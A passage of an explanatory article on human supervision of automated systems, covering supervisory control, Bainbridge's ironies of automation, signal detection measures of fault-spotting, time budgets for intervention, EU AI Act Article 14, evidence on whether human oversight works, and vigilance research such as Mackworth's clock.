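# Human supervision of automated systems: why monitoring fails and how to design a job people can do

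## What supervising a machine involves

In human supervision of automated systems, a machine does the work while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when needed. Engineers and psychologists call this arrangement supervisory control. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, control-room operators supervise refineries and power stations, and programmers supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. The person in charge is the supervisor, though AI law and research often use "overseer". Most knowledge about the job comes from human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together. Its researchers have studied supervision since about 1950, mainly in aviation and industrial process control, and much of their work concerns why capable, motivated people do it badly.

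### Sheridan's definition and the five functions

The concept comes mainly from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report on air defence for the US Army, traces it to his interest in long-range space flight. A radio signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed that equipment on board make the moment-to-moment corrections while people on the ground tell it what to achieve.

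In 1983 Sheridan chaired a workshop on the subject for the Committee on Human Factors of the US National Research Council, and the workshop's report gives a strict definition and a broad one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop by itself. Closing a loop means measuring the process, comparing the measurement with a target, acting on the difference and measuring again. In the broad sense, the computer may only condense raw data into a display, or expand a short command into many detailed actions without checking the result. The two can look the same to the supervisor, who sees the process and acts on it through the computer and may not know whether the computer is correcting itself.

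Sheridan divided the work of supervising an automated system into five functions. For example, an operator at a chemical plant may look after a reactor that makes resin in batches, while a controller keeps the temperature on a programmed curve by opening and closing a cooling valve. The operator plans by choosing the grade of resin, the temperature curve and the conditions for stopping a batch early. The operator then teaches the computer (the workshop report calls this "instructing") by entering the curve and the limits. While the batch runs, the operator monitors it by watching the displays and occasionally making small changes to a set point, the controller's target value. If the temperature climbs away from the curve, the operator intervenes by cutting the feed or working the valve by hand. Afterwards the operator learns, perhaps that this grade runs hot in summer, and plans the next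 batch differently.

The functions repeat on different time scales. Monitoring and small adjustments form their own short cycle. An intervention usually leads back to teaching, because the operator has to give the computer a new target before returning control to it. Learning leads back to planning at much longer intervals.

Sheridan sometimes included functions beyond these five. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, listed discovering that the computer has failed or finished as a separate function, and *Automation*, a short undated statement by Sheridan, listed diagnosing problems as one. Both additions fall between monitoring and intervening. They matter to designers because an operator can watch attentively, have full authority to act, and still fail if they cannot work out what is wrong.

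The balance between the functions also changes with the state of the plant. The workshop report considers them in four modes of operation: starting and stopping, normal running, managing faults, and maintenance. Monitoring occurs in all four, and planning mainly in starting and stopping. In the nuclear power stations of the time, electronics triggered the emergency systems when conditions became extremely abnormal, while the operators took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures entirely themselves. One person also often supervises many controllers. The resin operator, with eight reactors on one screen, cannot know everything happening in all of them and depends on the computer to pick out what deserves attention.

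### Approving, watching and reviewing

A supervisor's options depend on when they see an action. A supervisor "in the loop" approves each action before the machine carries it out. A supervisor "on the loop" watches the machine act and can stop or override it. A supervisor may also review actions afterward. Suppose the reactor's controller calculates that a batch needs a dose of inhibitor, a chemical that slows the reaction. With the operator in the loop, a message appears, and the pump doesn't start until the operator presses a button. With the operator on the loop, the pump starts unless the operator stops it. Under review, somebody reads the next morning that the controller dosed the batch.

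People use these labels loosely, so it is usually clearer to ask what happens if the supervisor does nothing. With a supervisor in the loop, the action does not happen, and a distracted operator delays the plant's work. With a supervisor on the loop, the action goes ahead, and a distracted operator has in effect consented to it. Under review, the action has already happened, so review alone is a poor safeguard for actions that nobody can undo.

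Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, divides these further. It separates a machine that acts after approval from one that acts unless vetoed within a limited time, and a machine that always reports what it has done from one that reports only when asked. A supervisor with ten seconds to veto has quite a different job from one with ten minutes. If the machine reports only on request, review depends on someone thinking to ask.

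The Patriot air defence missile system is an example of supervision on the loop. According to Hawley and colleagues, crews in both Gulf wars used it against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. It engaged those missiles successfully, but it also misclassified objects it was tracking and engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, particularly in the second war. The monitoring operators did not prevent these engagements. Hawley and colleagues still see no way back to manual control, given how fast modern threats approach.

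### Fitts's list and the leftover tasks

Someone first has to decide which tasks the person gets. For decades engineers had a rule of thumb for this, which came from a planning study on air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) listed what people did better than the machines of the day and what the machines did better.

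| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
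| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Many later readers took this as an instruction to give each task to whichever side does it better, but Fitts and colleagues were more careful. They said that they could not foresee what machines people would build, that costs, training and the upkeep of skills also affect how tasks should be divided, and that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. They also concluded that monitoring, the job this rule tends to produce, is one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. They proposed that machines should monitor people, for example by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. But they treated the claim that people monitor badly as a hypothesis that researchers still had to test in places such as power plants and military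 lookout posts.

The rule's flaw is that it compares person and machine one task at a time. Whenever engineers build a machine that does another task better than a person, that task moves to the machine's column, and tasks rarely move back. Machines now learn patterns from data and pick out faint signals in noise, so several tasks have already left the person's column. Hawley and colleagues describe a later version of the rule, which is to let the machine do anything it can. This version is usually credited to Alphonse Chapanis, one of the ten psychologists behind the 1951 report. It leaves the person with whatever is too hard or too expensive to automate.

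Nobody chose those remaining tasks to suit a person or to fit together. Hawley and colleagues describe two problems that can result. The workload may not match what a person can do, and too little work can be more troublesome than too much. The tasks may also make no sense as a set, so that the operator never develops a working understanding of the process. In the resin plant, for example, the controller might handle temperature, pressure and feed, leaving the operator to draw a sample every two hours, clear a filter that sticks, acknowledge alarms, and deal with a runaway reaction. The operator appears to have enough to do, but the routine tasks don't teach them how to handle a runaway reaction, which is the one task that justifies having a person there.

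Jordan, whom the Army report quotes, argued in 1963 that engineers should stop comparing people with machines and instead design tasks for the two to do together. His idea seems to have had little immediate effect on practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, makes the classic case against giving operators whatever work is left over after automation. She pointed out that designers who try to remove operators because they think operators are unreliable make errors too, and that those errors can be a major source of operating problems. Operators are also left with the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. In an automated plant, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call somebody more experienced who can.

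Taking over from a controller requires practised manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with the fewest possible actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use. Someone who once ran the reactor by hand, but has since spent three years watching a controller do it, may be a novice again when the controller fails. They overcool the vessel, wait, see the temperature fall too far, and cannot tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or they misjudged the valve. They are also taking over because something is wrong, so the process probably needs unusual actions from someone more skilled and less busy than average.

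Diagnosis requires knowledge, and people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this experience. She mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

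An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over quickly from a failing automatic controller doesn't have that time, and has to act on whatever information they can gather.

Bainbridge took laboratory studies of vigilance to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants traditionally made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If the reactor's cooling pipes slowly clog, the controller opens the valve a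 little further each hour and the temperature stays on its curve. The temperature display looks normal until the valve is fully open and the controller can't add any more cooling.

A more serious irony, according to Bainbridge, is that plant owners install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. When engineers can fully specify a decision, the computer makes it faster than the operator could, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at a higher level, whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is hard to see why it should determine which ones to accept.

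This step seems to hold best where the operator has only the information the computer has. An operator who could never calculate the cooling curve can still take a sample and see that the resin is too thick. Whether the check is worth having depends a good deal on whether the supervisor has separate evidence of this kind, and a designer can find that out before hiring anyone.

Bainbridge based the paper on other people's studies, some of them preliminary, and on cases she knew, not on an experiment of her own. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She thought they might do this because the job was very boring but carried great responsibility, and gave them no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that responsibility required.

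Bainbridge saw a paradox in automation, which gives the operator a task that only someone controlling the process directly can do. A reliable system may therefore be harder to supervise than an unreliable one. Frequent alarms give an operator plenty of practice, but if the controller fails once in five years, the practice has to come from somewhere else. She suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She thought some of these jobs could be done. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, though, she wanted the plant to shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

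### Measuring how well a supervisor detects faults

Bainbridge's argument predicts that supervisors will miss faults. Researchers use signal detection theory to measure how many they miss and whether a change to the job helps. Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) describes the theory as applicable wherever someone has to tell two types of stimulus apart. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* uses the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour in a scan. If there is a tumour, the radiologist either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If there is none, the radiologist either reports one anyway (a false alarm) or reports nothing (a correct rejection).

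Suppose the resin plant's controller passes 1,000 batches in a year, and a supervisor checks the record of each one for faults the controller missed. Twenty of the batches are faulty.

| | Supervisor reports a fault | Supervisor reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty batches | 15 hits | 5 misses | 20 |
| Sound batches | 49 false alarms | 931 correct rejections | 980 |

The base rate, the share of all batches that are faulty, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate, the share of faulty batches that the supervisor reports, is 15 ÷ 20 = 75%. The false alarm rate, the share of sound batches that the supervisor wrongly reports, is 49 ÷ 980 = 5%. Plain accuracy is of little use here, because the supervisor is right about 946 batches, or 94.6%, while one who passed every batch without opening a record would be right about 98%.

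Neither rate is enough by itself, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by reporting every batch. The theory therefore uses two separate measures. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a supervisor can tell faulty batches from sound ones. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence the supervisor needs before reporting a fault. The usual model assumes that each record gives the supervisor some amount of evidence of a fault. These amounts form a bell curve for sound batches and a second bell curve, of the same width but further up the scale, for faulty ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The supervisor reports every batch whose evidence lies above the criterion.

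Both measures are calculated from the z-scores of the two rates. A rate's z-score is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, which is 0.674 for 75% and −1.645 for 5%. Notes from the University of Birmingham give d′ as the difference between the two z-scores. The criterion is minus half their sum.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.674 − (−1.645) = 2.32

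c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.674 − 1.645) = 0.49

A supervisor with a d′ of zero cannot tell faulty batches from sound ones. A worked example from McMaster University combines the same hit rate with a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.96. A criterion of zero lies midway between the two peaks. This supervisor's criterion is positive, so they lean towards passing a batch when in doubt.

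The same supervisor, no better or worse at reading records, could produce very different results by moving the criterion. These are the figures that the model gives for a d′ of 2.32:

| Criterion | Faults caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Share of reports that are real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 (lenient) | 18 | 147 | 11% |
| 0.49 (as in the example) | 15 | 49 | 23% |
| 1.17 (strict) | 10 | 10 | 50% |

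A rise in the hit rate after a new training course does not show that people have become better at seeing faults, because they may just be reporting faults more readily. A change of instructions can move the criterion in this way. Raising d′ takes something that makes faults easier to tell from sound items, such as a better display or more skill.

The best criterion depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, the supervisor's criterion keeps total harm lowest if a missed fault does about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. A record right at the criterion is e^(c × d′), or about 3.1, times as likely to come from a faulty batch as from a sound one. Sound batches outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1, and 49 ÷ 3.1 is about 16. If a missed fault does 100 times as much harm, the best criterion would have the supervisor catch about 93% of the faults and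 raise false alarms on a fifth of the sound batches.

The chance that a flagged batch is faulty also depends on the base rate of faults. If the controller improves until only 2 batches in 1,000 are faulty, and the supervisor's hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same, the supervisor still flags about 51 batches a year. On average, only one in 34 of those is faulty.

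## Deciding what the human is for and whether the job can be done

A supervisor whose reports are wrong 33 times out of 34 may still be worth employing. The arrangement is probably a good one if each report leads to a short laboratory test and a missed fault sends a bad batch to a customer, but probably not if each report means scrapping a batch. The plant can't judge whether the supervisor is worth employing until it decides what the supervisor is for. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard against the risks of AI without specifying what it should involve.

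### What the person is there to do

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they describe three aims, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes control when the machine fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. This requires situation awareness, which is knowing the system's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. In error detection, the person looks for bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides the machine when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the two together do better than either would alone.

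A supervisor can detect errors without achieving synergy. The supervisor in the resin example caught 15 faults but raised 49 false alarms, so the plant made more wrong decisions with the supervisor than the controller made alone. In terms of harm, the supervisor is worth having only if a missed fault does more than about three times as much damage as a false alarm (49 ÷ 15). Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report that critics find little evidence that people and AI systems can reliably make better decisions together than either makes alone. A designer who only needs error detection shouldn't promise synergy as well.

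A person may also be there to judge whether a result is acceptable, which is separate from whether it is correct. For example, a hiring model might predict performance accurately but do so partly from applicants' gender. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people are better than AI systems at weighing ethical considerations and judging unusual individual cases. Bainbridge's objection to using human judgement to check a better decision-maker is weaker here, because a person can decide that an employer should not use gender without being better than the model at predicting performance. But someone has to give the supervisor a standard to apply.

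An organisation may also want someone who is answerable when things go wrong. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they could affect it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of their own actions. On this view, an organisation can't make someone responsible just by naming them. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, gives some support from the supervisor's side. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift blame from designers to individual supervisors, who become scapegoats. Responsibility is therefore a poor purpose for a post by itself, because it comes with being able to prevent harm, and a supervisor who lacks that ability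 is only someone for the organisation to blame.

### Four questions to ask about the post

Sterz and colleagues hold that a supervisor is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A designer can fairly easily turn each of these conditions into a question about a proposed post.

| Condition | Question | A post that fails |
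|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can the supervisor do something that changes the outcome? | The stop button does not work, or managers ignore objections by default |
| Epistemic access | Will the supervisor know that something is wrong and which action would help? | The display shows a normal temperature while the cooling pipes clog |
| Self-control | Can an ordinary person stay attentive and free to act for the whole shift? | Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
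| Fitting intentions | Does the supervisor want to prevent the harm, and do their incentives agree? | Productivity targets reward quick acceptance of the machine's outputs |

The power a supervisor needs depends on the machine. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that staff can disregard its recommendation and report problems to the supplier. A designer can check whether supervisors have enough power by counting how many of last year's objections changed anything.

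Gaube and colleagues break the question of knowledge into three parts: whether the right information reaches the supervisor in time, whether the supervisor notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. Each failure has a different remedy. With the clogging pipes, training people to watch the temperature display more closely wouldn't help, but showing how far the valve has opened would. If the valve position is already on the screen but nobody looks at it, an alert might work. If operators see it but don't realise what it means, training might. The supervisor needs only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.

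The question about attention concerns an ordinary person, so a job that only an exceptionally disciplined employee could do fails it. The question about intentions is the hardest for a designer to answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, acknowledges that designers may not be able to prevent people with conflicting interests from supervising badly, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

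A single "no" is enough to reject a post, but four "yes" answers are less conclusive than "if and only if" implies, because the conditions use words such as "sufficient" without specifying how much is enough. A designer can usually work out at least how much time is enough.

### A time budget

The time available runs from the first sign that a person could notice to the last moment when acting still prevents the harm. The time needed is the time to notice the sign, understand it and act. Suppose the feed valve on the resin reactor sticks open and the vessel overflows 8 seconds after a high-level alarm sounds. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice which of eight reactors is in alarm, 6 to understand that the valve has stuck, not the level sensor, and 2 to close a second valve.

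3 + 6 + 2 = 11 seconds needed, 8 seconds available

The operator needs 6 seconds but has only 3, so nobody can do this job as it stands. Better training might reduce the time needed, but even halving it would leave no time to spare.

The time available must also exceed the total of the three figures, because they are averages. Suppose they vary independently, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 0.5 seconds. The total then has a standard deviation of about 2.3 seconds. If it follows a bell curve, the operator responds within the 8-second limit about one time in ten, and would need about 15 seconds of warning to succeed 19 times in 20. Even that is probably optimistic, because response times tend to include a few very slow ones and the calculation assumes that the operator is at the desk and awake. Measured takeover times are a better basis for the calculation than a designer's guesses.

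One remedy is to slow the machine. Halving the feed rate doubles the warning to 16 seconds, and on the same assumptions the operator would then succeed about 98 times in 100, but the feeding stage would take twice as long. This is worth considering when the decision needs a person and the process can be slowed. The Patriot crews did not have this option because they could not slow an incoming missile.

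For a stuck valve, an automatic stop is better. A level switch can close the second valve within a second, without a diagnosis of the fault, and the operator's job becomes testing the switch and restarting the feed after it trips. Automatic stops suit faults that engineers can specify in advance, in processes where stopping is safe. They are much less suitable for an aircraft in flight. Gaube and colleagues think real-time supervision may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI models, which might also need guardrails that engineers put in place before deployment.

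The plant could instead have the person review its operations later. A reviewer cannot prevent tonight's overflow, but can notice that one type of valve sticks every few weeks and have it replaced. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight. In their medical example, the systemic overseer is a designer who watches a diagnostic tool's performance over many cases and eventually has it retrained, while a radiologist corrects the tool's report on an individual patient. Later review is enough only if the plant can tolerate an occasional overflow, for example because a basin catches the spilled resin.

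If none of these remedies is enough, Bainbridge's advice not to build the plant still applies. Following it may only mean redesigning one step, for example by feeding the reactor from a tank too small to overfill it.

The worst choice is to leave the operator 8 seconds to act, with a procedure telling them to respond promptly. The operator then counts as a safeguard, and the plant may go without a level switch as a result. Gaube and colleagues call the general danger an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

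### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems classified as high-risk to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build them into the system, or the organisation using it can put them in place.

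The people assigned to the task must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or silence instead of checking the evidence. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the European Commission's *Article 14* summary adds that at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border control.

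These requirements cover most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, and less of what they mean by self-control. The law refers to awareness of automation bias, but experiments give good reason to expect that people can know about the bias and still have it. Article 14 also sets no minimum hit rate or response time, so a provider could supply every listed ability and still create the post with 8 seconds of warning.

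Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The rules will cover a system already on the market before its date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

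*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of them to the content of Article 14. One affects supervisors indirectly, because organisations that previously had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### Green's objection and the reply to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Many policies allow a government to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees the final decision, and legislators have mostly assumed that people can do this. If people cannot, Green writes, the policies have the "perverse effect of alleviating scrutiny of government algorithms" and leave the original problems in place.

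Sterz and colleagues summarise evidence that people often miss a system's errors because they rely on it too much, and at other times override it when it is right. Training and confidence scores help in some studies and not in others. A supervisor who cannot do the job also creates a political problem by making the algorithm look acceptable. Green therefore wants institutions to show that people can oversee a particular system before a rule depends on that oversight.

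Gaube and colleagues defend human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against risks that technical measures cannot eliminate. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators caught a machine's errors, and add that designers are learning how to help them. In one method, conformal prediction, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For some tasks, restricting the person to this set made the joint decisions more accurate.

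This reply shows that some supervisory posts can work, which is compatible with Green's complaint that the rules let governments proceed without finding out which ones do. Gaube and colleagues also agree with him that having a supervisor guarantees nothing by itself, and they list evaluating oversight among the unsolved problems.

People still disagree about what to do without evidence that a supervisor can or cannot do the job. If an organisation would use the system anyway, adding a supported supervisor seems better than adding none, provided that nobody relaxes another safeguard because of it. If the law permits the system only because it has a supervisor, calling the supervisor "perhaps the final safeguard" is a weak defence, because without the supervisor there would be no system to guard against. In that case, Green seems right to demand evidence.

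### An experiment with discriminatory recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would filter out discrimination by an AI system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay.

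The researchers trained models on the results to predict which applicants would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. It was about 85% accurate, compared with about 91% for the generic model, though the researchers had no separate test data.

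Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from the fair model and 477 from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that the model took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

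The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The models' weak influence still changed who the professionals chose. Professionals deciding alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair model did not favour women but were still biased by nationality, while those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own stated preferences influenced their choices equally strongly in all three groups.

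Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The experiment is good evidence that having an informed professional review a biased model's recommendations does not remove the bias, but weaker evidence that no supervisor could remove it. The professionals had a fair amount of causal power and epistemic access, since they could reject any recommendation and knew what was wrong with the model. But their pay rewarded picking strong performers, not treating applicants equally. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This looks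 like a failure of the fourth condition, fitting intentions, which an employer could address. The task was also artificial, since few employers hire people to add up numbers.

### One pilot at the controls

An aviation regulator had a job examined before allowing it, much as Green recommends. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that during the cruise on long flights, one pilot should stay at the controls while the other sleeps. The autopilot would be engaged throughout, so the lone pilot would mainly supervise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots in the cockpit.

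Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on a survey of pilots, interviews with industry, earlier research and two simulator experiments for their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. For each scenario in a flight, they asked what the second pilot contributes now and what would replace it.

Several of the problems Rutten and colleagues found concern time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within 15 seconds, and they could not establish that this was feasible. They also found no instrument that could detect a lone pilot's illness as well as a colleague can. In an older simulator study of subtle incapacitation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. The sleeping pilot could not simply take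 over on waking either, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

The lone pilot's work also had weaknesses. In one simulator study, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other study, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport and corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

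Some results favoured the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise. However, few pilots took part, and the test left out the hardest part because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Pilots also already fly alone while a colleague takes a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, but the proposed solo periods would last two hours or more.

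Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that the flights would be less safe, and the manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems that might compensate for the missing pilot. The conclusion still counted against the proposal, because the people who wanted the change had to show that it would be as safe. The report gives the researchers' opinion, not EASA's, but the aviation press article *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA would need further research and new cockpit technology before it could recommend going ahead.

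## Watching for rare faults over long periods

A pilot flying alone during cruise would spend most of that time waiting for something to go wrong. Radar operators in Britain's Royal Air Force had much the same job during the Second World War, watching a screen for the blips of German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of a 1993 US report on tank crews, the air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

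### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's test imitated the radar screen. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a 6-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one equal step each second. A dozen times every 20 to 30 minutes the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

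Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Researchers call this decline in detecting rare signals over a period of watching the vigilance decrement. Other laboratories soon found it too. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three early curves. Observers in one laboratory detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% at the end, while in the other two, detection fell from about 70% to just over 50%. Observers in the first laboratory did better at the end of their watch than the others did at the start, so a designer may gain as much from making faults easier to see as from stopping the decline.

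Most of the loss in detection comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that for stationary signals the loss was small, rapid and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals to tired eyes. He also complained that almost all the studies left out critical details and most gave observers too little practice. In later work he found that at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is therefore too long to use for scheduling, because most of the loss has already happened by then.

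A half-hour break brought Mackworth's observers back to their starting level, and feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. The effect of encouragement is less clear. In one condition, observers also waited for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply after an hour, when the message came and told them to try harder. Yet Klein and Feltmate report that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. In another condition, a second display showed when an aircraft was entering a supposed danger zone. Mackworth had told observers to be on high alert at that moment and expect more signals, but this had no effect either. The call probably helped because it broke the monotony, though Mackworth's design can't prove this, since the call both interrupted the observers and urged them on. A sign above the screen telling operators to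 stay alert is unlikely to be worth the trouble.

Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* describes how Brian Shackel took the test in 1952 during several nights without sleep, and his scores never fell. He paced the room and counted the clicks. When the pointer was one space ahead of his count, he pressed the button, usually within the 15 seconds allowed for a correct detection. Shackel found the counting hard, but easier than sitting and staring. His score therefore did not measure what the researchers thought it did.

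### Three reasons for missing more

Mackworth counted the pointer skips that observers missed. Supervisors can miss more faults late in a watch because their sensitivity has fallen, because their criterion for reporting a fault has become stricter, or because they are looking away from the display part of the time. Any of these changes can lower the hit rate by the same amount, so the hit rate alone doesn't show which one occurred.

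Take a supervisor who starts with a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion of 0.5, much like the one who checks the resin plant's records. In the bell-curve model, the hit rate is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′ ÷ 2 − c, and the false alarm rate is the share below −d′ ÷ 2 − c. Raising the criterion to 1.0 gives

hit rate: 1.15 − 0.5 = 0.65 (74%) becomes 1.15 − 1.0 = 0.15 (56%)

false alarm rate: −1.15 − 0.5 = −1.65 (5%) becomes −1.15 − 1.0 = −2.15 (1.6%)

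The table compares this with the other two possibilities.

| What has changed | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ as measured | Criterion as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 74% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| The supervisor wants more evidence | 56% | 1.6% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Faults have become harder to tell apart from sound items | 56% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| The supervisor isn't looking a quarter of the time | 56% | 3.7% | 1.9 | 0.8 |

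The last three rows look the same to a manager who counts only missed faults. Their false alarm rates differ only slightly, and inattention looks like a mixture of the other two changes. But the remedies differ. An interruption may help an operator whose mind has wandered, while a better display won't.

A stricter criterion may not need correcting. In 1,000 batches, 20 of them faulty, the plant misses between three and four more faults under the stricter criterion but has 33 fewer false alarms. The plant is worse off only if a missed fault does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

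### The dispute over what declines

The psychologist Donald Broadbent proposed at a 1961 symposium that observers were changing their criterion for reporting a signal, not losing sensitivity. In 1965 he and Margaret Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds and asked them to report the occasional brighter one and say how sure they were. They found no fall in d′, the measure of sensitivity. But Jane Mackworth and Taylor had found one in 1963, using a clock hand that moved steadily and sometimes paused. Their observers' d′ fell even when the task forced them to choose between alternatives, so a change in criterion could not explain the fall.

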